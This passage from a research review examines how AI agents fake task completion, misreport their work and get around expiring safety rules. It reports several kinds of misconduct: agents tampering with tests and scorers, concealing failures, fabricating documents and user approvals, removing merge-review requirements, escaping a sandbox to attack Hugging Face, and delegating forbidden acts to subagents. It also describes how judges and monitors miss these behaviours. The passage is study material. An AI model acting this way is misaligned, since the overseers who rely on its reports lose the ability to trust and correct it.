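| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
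| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gap shows that three of the models benefited from the false picture, but it doesn't show that they meant to. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, with no mention of tomatoes that needed water. In another game from the same set, a model that seemed to accept being switched off had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect.

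More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. That share was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest figure among the 20 models, 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8.

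These rates cover more than spoofing. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using. It did free the space, so a flag saying so would have been true.

A small change in wording can also affect whether an agent cheats. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When the instructions defined "your ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the change is large enough to suggest that Astra had thought the engine was allowed, or at least not clearly forbidden.

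Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 45 as test tampering and 87 as spoofing of some other measure. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the collection can't be used to estimate a rate because it doesn't count the times when nothing went wrong.

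Faisal reports a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. These agents broke a safety restriction to get credit, whereas an agent that spoofs a completion flag fakes success to end a restriction.

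### Fake passes that spread between agents

An agent may also fake a pass because it copied another agent's work. Hu and colleagues first trained four small open models on programming problems with the ordinary, exploitable test software. All four learned to fake passes, both when the prompt described the three ways of doing so and when the models had read documents about the testing environment during earlier training. Prompts that forbade faking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

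The researchers then used two of the trained models as sources. Each source supplied up to ten submissions that had passed the ordinary tests, and a different model used them as examples while solving a new problem. One source mostly added a configuration file that changed the test report. The other mostly ended the test run early. With ten examples, the other models produced confirmed hacks in these shares of their submissions:

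| Model given the examples | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it resembles a normal, reusable part of a test setup, while a bare command to exit has no obvious connection to the problem. Most of the smaller open models copied almost nothing, perhaps because they could not recognise or carry out the trick. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5.5, which is strong at programming.

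In some tests, only the first model in a chain saw the source's work, and each later model learned from the previous model's submissions. The fakes could still persist. On hard problems, early exits became more common along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. The excuses that came with the code also became more frequent and more persuasive. Fewer hacks got through when a programmer or a separate checker reviewed the code, although checkers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

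A safety rule that ends when tests pass can lapse even if the agent is not trying to escape it or get credit for the task. For example, the agent may copy a configuration file because it looks useful, and the file may change the test system so that the tests pass. Removing the incentive to spoof the completion signal would not prevent this, so the operator also needs a test system that the agent's files cannot change.

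### Asking about one action while taking another

Even a careful evaluator is of little use for training if the agent can alter the evaluator's feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called decoupled approval to address this. A supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns from that score alone. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The score then changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

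Suppose the delivery robot can either drive on, which deserves 8 points, or forge its flag, which deserves 0. Forging also corrupts the feedback channel, so the robot receives 10 points whatever score the supervisor gave. If the supervisor scores the action the robot has just taken, driving on earns 8 and forging earns 10, so the robot learns to forge.

Now suppose the robot asks about an action drawn separately from the one it takes. If it forges half the time, a question about driving on gets the true score of 8 half the time and a corrupted 10 otherwise, for an average of 9. A question about forging gets 0 or 10 equally often, for an average of 5. The corruption raises both averages, but driving on still has the higher one.

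| How the robot learns | Average score for driving on | Average score for forging |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the action taken | 8 | 10 |
| Decoupled, forges half the time | 9 | 5 |
| Decoupled, forges nine times in ten | 9.8 | 9 |
| Decoupled, forges half the time, corruption favours forging | 4 | 5 |

The same result holds for a policy-gradient learner, which raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to its score. Let the taken action a add a corruption c(a) to the true score A(b) of the queried action b. The expected update is

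E[(A(b) + c(a)) ∇ log π(b)] = E[A(b) ∇ log π(b)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇ log π(b)]

Here π(b) is the probability that the policy chooses b, and ∇ log π(b) is the direction of change that makes b more likely. The expectation splits into a product because the policy draws a and b independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, and so the corruption contributes nothing on average.

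The method requires the corruption to be the same whatever the agent asks about, as the table's last row shows. In that row, forging the flag also makes the channel return 10 for questions about forging and 0 for questions about driving on. Because the corruption now depends on the query, the robot again learns to forge. The third row shows another limit, which is that the honest signal shrinks as the robot forges more often. That signal would vanish if forging corrupted the channel permanently.

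The supervisor must also recognise when a proposed action would forge the flag, and judge what would follow. That is a lot to assume when the action is a change to a large program. If the supervisor can do this, the method addresses the robot's incentive to escape the speed limit as well as its desire for credit. The robot learns only from the supervisor's opinion of single actions, so it gets no separate reward for the distance it could cover once the limit is gone. If an operator adds such a reward, the robot again gains from the limit expiring.

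### Separating escape from credit

No safety rule ends when the tests pass in the programming tasks used by Hu and colleagues or in those used in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Their rates therefore measure how readily agents fake completion for credit or out of habit. To measure how readily agents fake it to escape a safety rule, researchers would need the comparison suggested earlier for the delivery robot, where the rule expires in one version of the task and stays in force in the other.

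Two existing designs come close to testing for this kind of tampering. One is Absent Supervisor, a task in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, in which a hazardous shortcut costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present. The language models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The agent cannot send the supervisor away, so the task cannot show whether it would try. The result also suggests a problem for any such experiment, because an agent that ignores a rule while it is in force gains nothing when the rule ends.

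Gui's agents worked in a read-only plan mode like Claude Code's, except that the restriction lasted for the whole run. Gui noticed some agents testing whether they could write to a location, but did not count these tests as cheating because the agents were not trying to find the answer. The tests would be among the most interesting results in a study of escape.

A direct experiment could give a coding agent a problem with one wrong test, so that it cannot pass honestly. The agent would have no internet access while it works on the problem. It would earn nothing for passing, but would earn points for later work that is easier with internet access. Access would open when the tests pass in one version of the experiment and stay closed throughout in the other. If the agent fakes more passes in the version where access can open, the extra fakes are evidence that it is trying to escape the restriction.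 The fakes in the closed version show how often it cheats out of habit.

The experiment needs one more version, in which access opens but is useless for the later work, because telling an agent that passing lifts a restriction may draw its attention to the flag, and that alone could increase fakes. The agent would also have to respect the restriction, which the experimenter could check by leaving a way around it and recording whether the agent uses it.

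## Agents that report unfinished work as done

When an agent's own statement sets the completion flag, the agent can set it falsely without altering a test or a sensor. If the delivery robot's operator accepts the message "parcel delivered" as proof, the robot can lift its speed limit by sending that message from anywhere on its route.

### How an agent decides that it has finished

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a reply. If the reply calls a tool, such as a command to read a file, ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model calls a finishing tool, replies without calling any tool, or reaches a limit on steps. Unless the developer adds a check, only the model's decision to stop determines whether the task counts as finished.

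A completion flag that an agent sets by reporting "done" is the easiest kind to set falsely. A false report takes as many words as a true one, and it always sets the flag. In the inequality pG > k, p is therefore as high as it can be, and k is close to zero unless someone penalizes false claims.

Some agents never report failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined four agent designs in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps for payments, shopping, music and so on, where an agent ends its task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times that they wrote anything, so their reports showed only that the agent had stopped.

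### How often the claim is false

Advani calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the data in its environment show that it did not. The larger part of the study covers 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation in which software compares the final database with what the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure.

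False success made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 48 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks. Rates also varied between models, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These figures are shares of failed runs, but an operator who receives the message "done" needs to know how often that message is false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of all claims of success were false, rising to 11 or 12 percent in airline and retail tasks.

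Advani examined failed AppWorld runs in which the agent had written a status, including only the two designs that sometimes admitted failure. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of these 1,879 runs, or 75.8 percent. The status is a database entry, so this result does not depend on interpreting the agent's wording. But the models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

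Advani suggests that the telecom figure is low because the simulated customer can independently check the agent's work. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the customer can act too, so an agent that announces a repair may learn before the conversation ends that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 false successes in a single domain.

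Telecom agents may also have reported false success less often because they gave up and transferred the customer more often. Advani classed 79 percent of telecom failures as honest, and that class includes every transfer to a human, so more transfers would lower the rate of false success even if nobody had checked anything. Running the same tasks with a customer who cannot inspect the phone would help to separate this explanation from the effect of checking.

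### Reviews of files that the agent never read

An agent can also complete part of a task and report the whole task as done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, in which agents review a collection of files, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the record of tool calls to determine what each agent had seen. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results.

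Even so, the twelve models left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent's final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
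| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen part of every file. Agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed even more, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents increased the number of files covered, but it did not make agents more candid about the reviews that remained incomplete, and Claude models became more likely to mislead.

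### Stopping too early and failing to stop

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a related habit, drawing on experience training such agents. The agent guesses which tests an evaluator will run, writes a few easy ones of its own, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent writes a test that checks whether a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the agent has tampered with nothing, but the program is useless. Fu reports that forcing the agent to keep working helps a good deal, but gives no rates.

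Completing a task and deciding to stop are separate abilities. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested them separately with agents in simulated houses. Each agent saw one camera image at a time, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end with a report on the state of the task. They recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

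Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each achieved the goal in about 40 percent of episodes. Doubao achieved it and correctly reported success in 37.1 percent of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 percent. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without making a report, mostly by moving around the house.

Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9 percent of episodes. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65 and 88 percent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object.

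Better information about individual actions did not always help. When the researchers told agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correctly reported successes rose by less than one point, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

### Hidden failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gave agents tasks that they could not complete as asked. The 200 tasks involved obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. Each agent ended its run by calling a tool that delivered a final answer, and the user saw only that answer. On average, the eleven models concealed the problem in more than half the runs of every type:

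| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent concealed it |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file does not exist online | 60.7% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without saying so. In the last row, agents also fabricated the missing document in 45 percent of runs, and sometimes then analysed it as though they had downloaded it.

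Similar reports occur in ordinary work, where nobody has broken the tools. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. Many such claims accompany real work. In one session an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the task was unfinished because the agent had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository.

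### Approvals that nobody gave

Some safety rules end when someone approves the agent's work, and an agent can also misreport that approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. Language-model judges found that agents had oversold their work in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7 percent of Transluce's own, and rated the overselling as severe in 1.8 and 0.1 percent, respectively. In the severe cases, agents announced that a review had passed before it was complete, or invented a human's approval.

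In one session, an agent was supposed to interview its user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's. It then saved the list as settled decisions, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened the checks on their own work, and found severe cases in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions. One project required a reviewer's approval and a passing automatic check before new code could be merged into its main branch. The agent removed both requirements, merged its code and then restored them. It told the user only that the tests were passing and that it was merging.

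"No merging until a reviewer approves" is an expiring constraint, so these sessions come closer to escape from a safety rule than anything in the studies of false success. But the agents' reasons differed from those of a robot that wants to drive fast after its delivery. They often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient", because the rule kept them from finishing the task. An agent that wants only to finish has a motive to get round such a rule, so the sessions don't show that agents fake completion to be freer afterwards. Nearly half of the severe cases also came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules.

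### Error, inability, training or deception

Some false reports are simple mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But its own code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent seems to have believed its claim. The 37.24 percent includes such mistakes because the researchers compared each claim with the record and did not try to determine what the agent believed. Advani's figures have the same limit. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish an agent that misjudges the state of the task from one that uses the report as its default way to exit.

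Lack of ability is a weaker explanation for the unread files. Every collection fitted within the amount of text each model could take in at once, and nothing prevented an agent from opening another file or admitting that it had stopped. Guo and colleagues deliberately set tasks that agents could not complete, but the agents could still report the failure. In a later test, they gave agents a dedicated tool for doing so. When the file reader was broken, concealment fell from 92.5 to 25 percent, which suggests that most of those agents had already recognised the problem. Concealment fell only from 97.5 to 87.5 percent when the download tool was missing.

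Training that rewards confident endings could lead agents to make false reports without any plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they cannot see the work behind it, which would make the false report a case of specification gaming. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from reporting it done, and the two would differ only on longer jobs.

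Several results fit this account. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In the experiments described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that o3's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The form of the request also matters. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, concealment fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent in one model and by more than 20 points in two others. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by training otherwise identical agents, some with graders that can see the work and others with graders that cannot. OpenAI tried a partial remedy, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled users in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

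The best evidence for deliberate deception comes from records in which an agent notes the truth and then reports something else. One log in Guo and colleagues' study contains the line "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave the user a specific dose. In a session that Zhang quotes, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user it had converted the tests. Transluce tries to separate fabrication from error in its definition of a severe case. An agent qualifies on the grounds of flagrant conduct if it reported a result with no source at all, but not if it misread a real test result.

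Such records show that the agent had the truth available, but not whether it wanted the user to believe something false or was just producing the kind of ending that training had favoured. None of these studies applies the test of intention from Ward and colleagues, which could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the agent still writes the false report when the user is certain to hold the false belief anyway.

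*AgentDecept* (2026) compares tasks with and without added pressure. Deceptive reports by nine models were concentrated in tasks where an authority had issued a directive or a tool or file was corrupted. The researchers also tried to detect deception with probes, which are small classifiers usually trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish deceptive behaviour, but they caught only a limited share of it when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

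### Checking the claim

The obvious solution is to have someone or something else check the agent's work. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, because it is cheap and can read a long record quickly. Advani measured how well such judges detect false success using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

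Advani tried five judge models with several prompts on tau2-bench. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help.

The judges trusted confident language too much. They consistently rated honest failures as less complete than false successes, although the agent had failed in both. Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but that number is less informative. That test also compared two kinds of failure, so a judge that correctly marked every run as failed would score exactly 0.5.

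Simple classifiers that count words and phrases did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. If people reviewed one run in ten, they would find 72 percent of the false successes by using the classifier to choose the runs, compared with 13 percent by using the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were sound, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

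A newer model with a more specific job does much better. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record of commands and results. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. These figures use a different scale and different data from Advani's, but they show that weak results from 2025 models do not rule out automatic checking.

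The checker still depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation METR's analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every checker measures a proxy for the user's intention. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but cover only part of that intention. Model judges cover more of it, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Human experts are reliable but too slow and expensive to check everything. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checkers as agents improve. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that agents trained against their checker might learn to evade it.

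### A safety rule that ends when the agent says so

On tau2-bench and OverclaimBench, no safety rule ended when an agent reported success. The rates of false success reports on these benchmarks therefore indicate how often a rule that ends when the agent says it is done would end too early, even if the agent had no interest in escaping it.

Suppose the delivery robot declares 1,000 deliveries done and 70 of those declarations are false, the overall share estimated from Advani's data. If each declaration ends the speed limit, the limit ends too early 70 times. If a checker as accurate as Yang and colleagues' had to confirm each declaration first, it would miss about 9 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 21 true ones. Missing a false declaration is the more serious error, because a robot released too early may hit someone, while a robot held up after a real delivery only returns slowly.

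Those numbers assume that the robot gains nothing when the limit ends. If it earns more at full speed, even a small gain outweighs what it loses by making a false declaration, and training would favour more false declarations and declarations that pass the checker. A false claim may also be corrected too late. In Yang and colleagues' cases, agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running commands after a user challenged a claim. A robot released from the limit could drive fast for that long, plus however long it took anyone to notice the false claim.

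A rule that ends when the agent says it has finished can also last too long. A robot that behaved like InternVL would often deliver the parcel, say nothing and remain under the limit. An operator can avoid both errors by lifting the limit only when the recipient or a sensor outside the robot's control confirms the delivery. The robot's declaration would then only request a check, and confirmation could lift the limit even if the robot never declared anything.

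## Handing the task over

A handoff can end an agent's duties without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the delivery robot stops at the foot of some stairs, passes its parcel to a stair-climbing robot and reports "parcel handed over". The report is true, but only the stair-climbing robot's own rules now protect the people on the stairs.

### What moves and what stays

A handoff can transfer the work, accountability for the outcome, and the rules for doing the work, but these need not move together. *Overlaying Governance* takes its idea of delegation from contract law, where it means transferring contractual duties to another party. In its scheme, a human delegates to an agent, which may pass part of its authority to another agent. The human can limit the number of such steps.

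*Who is the 'I' in AI?* binds each agent to a human owner who is responsible for it, and treats the right to act as a separate, temporary credential. Accountability therefore doesn't transfer with the task. If Alice owns a trading agent, she stays accountable for it even after its permission to trade expires.

If only the owner is accountable, the agent may have no reason to be careful. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that human operators behave better partly because their conduct affects their own future, whereas the response to an AI system's mistake happens outside the process that chose the action. A fine on the owner adds nothing to k in the inequality pG > k unless the owner builds it into the agent's reward or training.

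Rules can stay behind as well, if the operator has attached them only to the first agent.

### When a transfer is real

A duty has moved only if the receiver has accepted it, knows what it involves, and has the time and means to carry it out. A nominal handoff records a transfer although one of these is missing:

| Missing condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | The delivery robot leaves the parcel on the stair robot's tray while the stair robot is switched off |
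| Information | The stair robot does not learn that the parcel contains glass |
| Time | The delivery robot lets go when the parcel is already sliding off the tray |
| Means | The stair robot has no working brake |

If the delivery robot's duties end when the database records the handoff, then in each case nobody is carrying them out.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well handoff notes preserve a duty. A language model acting as reviewer first identified an unmet condition in an office task, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A model, called separately, then wrote a handoff note. An executor chose the next action based on the note, without seeing the full policy.

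When the note stated the condition directly, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the note left the approval for someone else to handle later, the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8 percent of 120 runs. One note described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

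The executor had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats, so these rates measure a weakened note's effect on an executor that trusts it. Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 weakened notes by restoring the full condition: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorization cut the rate to 1.6 percent, but left the note just as misleading for the next reader.

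### Letting go just before the crash

An agent can benefit from handing over control when it is too late for anyone to prevent a failure. Suppose the operator deducts 20 points for a collision from whoever has control at the moment of impact. A robot that can no longer stop avoids the penalty by giving up control one step before impact, even though the receiver has no time to act.

Investigators have measured the timing of such transfers in cars. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. When the system switches off, it returns control to a driver who already had that duty.

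The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Its report, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), found that Autopilot gave up control an average of less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

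Counting only crashes in which Autopilot was on at the moment of impact would miss any crash where it had switched off half a second earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) avoids this by requiring companies to report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the 30-second threshold to allow for the time a handoff takes and for drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in.

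Tesla uses a five-second window in its own statistics and has described that window as conservative. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objects that dangerous automated driving can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. Both Tesla's window and NHTSA's longer one include crashes where the system switches off one second before impact. Only the longer window includes, for example, a crash where the driver took over from a bad manoeuvre ten seconds earlier. It also includes crashes unrelated to the automation, so a report to NHTSA does not assign fault.

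A window of any length misses crashes that are never recorded. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that Tesla received remote data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported US crashes.

These findings show how a counting method can miss harm, but not that Autopilot switched off to avoid blame. Software that recognises a hazard too late would produce the same timing, and NHTSA did not report any intent to evade. Showing evasion would require evidence such as the system switching off earlier when the counting window grew longer.

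In other crashes, drivers received control without the information or time they needed. In 55 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have turned off the steering assistance without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving system failed to detect glare and similar conditions, or did not warn the driver until just before impact.

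A driver can also override the automation. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found a driver had fully pressed the accelerator before hitting a house in Texas. A record that the automation was not in control at impact therefore doesn't show whether it handed over control or the driver overrode it.

### Harm that appears after the transfer

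An agent can also start something harmful and hand the task over before the harm appears. Suppose the parcel contains medicine that must stay cold. The delivery robot carries it for ten steps, and the stair robot, which has no cooler, needs five more. The delivery robot loses 1 point for each step it runs the cooler. After the cooler stops, the medicine stays cold for five steps and spoils in the sixth. The delivery robot earns 20 points for reaching the stairs, and the operator deducts 40 points from whichever robot is holding the medicine when it spoils.

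| Steps of cooling | When the medicine spoils | Delivery robot's score | Charge to stair robot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | Step 13 | 13 | 40 | −27 |
| 5 | Step 11 | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| 4 | Step 10 | −24 | 0 | −24 |

The delivery robot scores highest by turning off the cooler after five steps. This earns it 5 points more than doing the job properly, but leaves the two robots together 35 points worse off. A temperature check at the handoff would not reveal the problem because the medicine is still cold, so the stair robot would need to see the cooler's log.

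Suppose the operator also penalizes the delivery robot for medicine that spoils within two steps of the handoff. The robot then runs the cooler for seven steps, so the medicine spoils at step 13, just outside the window. Its gain falls from 5 points to 3, but the patient still gets spoiled medicine. The window must cover all five steps after the handoff to remove the gain. A 30-second window works for collisions, which happen quickly, but would miss most slow harms. If the operator can read the log, it can instead penalize whichever robot turned off the cooler, however late the damage appears.

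The delivery robot in this example benefits from the handoff only because its liability ends there. It doesn't fake anything or get extra credit for the handoff, so the case is closer to escaping a safety rule than to faking completion for a reward.

### Giving the forbidden act to another agent

A rule that names one agent may not cover the other agents that agent can call on. If the speed limit applies only to the delivery robot, that robot can send a faster robot along the pavement without breaking the rule. This is specification gaming, and it works even if the limit never expires.

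In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 49 harmful requests. Each model received the requests first directly, and then as a principal that could delegate to a subordinate running on the same model. When the models could delegate, the share of requests that were fully executed rose for four of them, including Qwen3-Max (from 14 to 63 percent) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 31 to 78 percent), and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Ying and colleagues suggest that some principals behave as if delegating also transfers the liability.

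The experiment does not isolate that explanation. The principals were also under pressure to perform, such as from a deadline. And "full execution" meant that the subordinate carried out the instruction it received, but the principal had sometimes removed the harm from that instruction. This matters less for DeepSeek, which passed on the harmful intent in 65 percent of tasks. An intervention that traced accountability cut that figure to 6 percent, as the liability explanation would predict, but it also raised GPT-5's rate of full execution from 37 to 53 percent.

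Delegation can also defeat a safety rule when the request is harmless. In *MasDrift* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions. In one, agents had to prepare a batch of payments but issue nothing until the user approved. That is an expiring constraint, and an agent breaks it by acting before the approval. The results below are averages over five models:

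| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.7% |
| Supervisors, one level | 2.7% |
| Supervisors, three levels | 19.8% |

Teams with supervisors also finished 97.1 percent of tasks, compared with about 86 percent for the other arrangements. When the user's constraint was lost, more than seven times in ten it was lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Extra levels in a team mostly added agents that could act on the faulty restatement. The deeper teams also made more handoffs and had more exposure to tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

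The choice of workers mattered too. When GPT-5.6 Sol led teams of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, agents took reserved actions in 24.9 percent of tasks under supervisor arrangements. When Sol filled every role, the rate was 1.0 percent. The constraint was missing about as often, but the Sol workers usually avoided reserved actions even without it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to the ordinary tendency to finish a job. Breaking the rule gave the agents no later freedom, so the results do not show a motive to escape the rule. The damage can still be serious. In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent running on Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

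The log may not show the violation either. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share resources such as a ticket queue. An agent may have technical permission to act on another agent's resource even though nobody assigned it that job. If it does, the other agent may miss a deadline, while the log shows a permitted action.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes that when one agent delegates to another, it pass on its constraints as signed records, and that the system check them before critical actions. Xu and colleagues tested two related designs. In one, each agent passed on a list of permissions that it could narrow but not widen. This stopped every reserved action, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls the work required. The other design checked every call against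 a policy derived from the user's original request. It reduced reserved actions for every set of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The main tests automatically approved every request for confirmation, so they do not show how well a real user would catch the remaining violations.

### Why an indifferent agent may not pass the rule on

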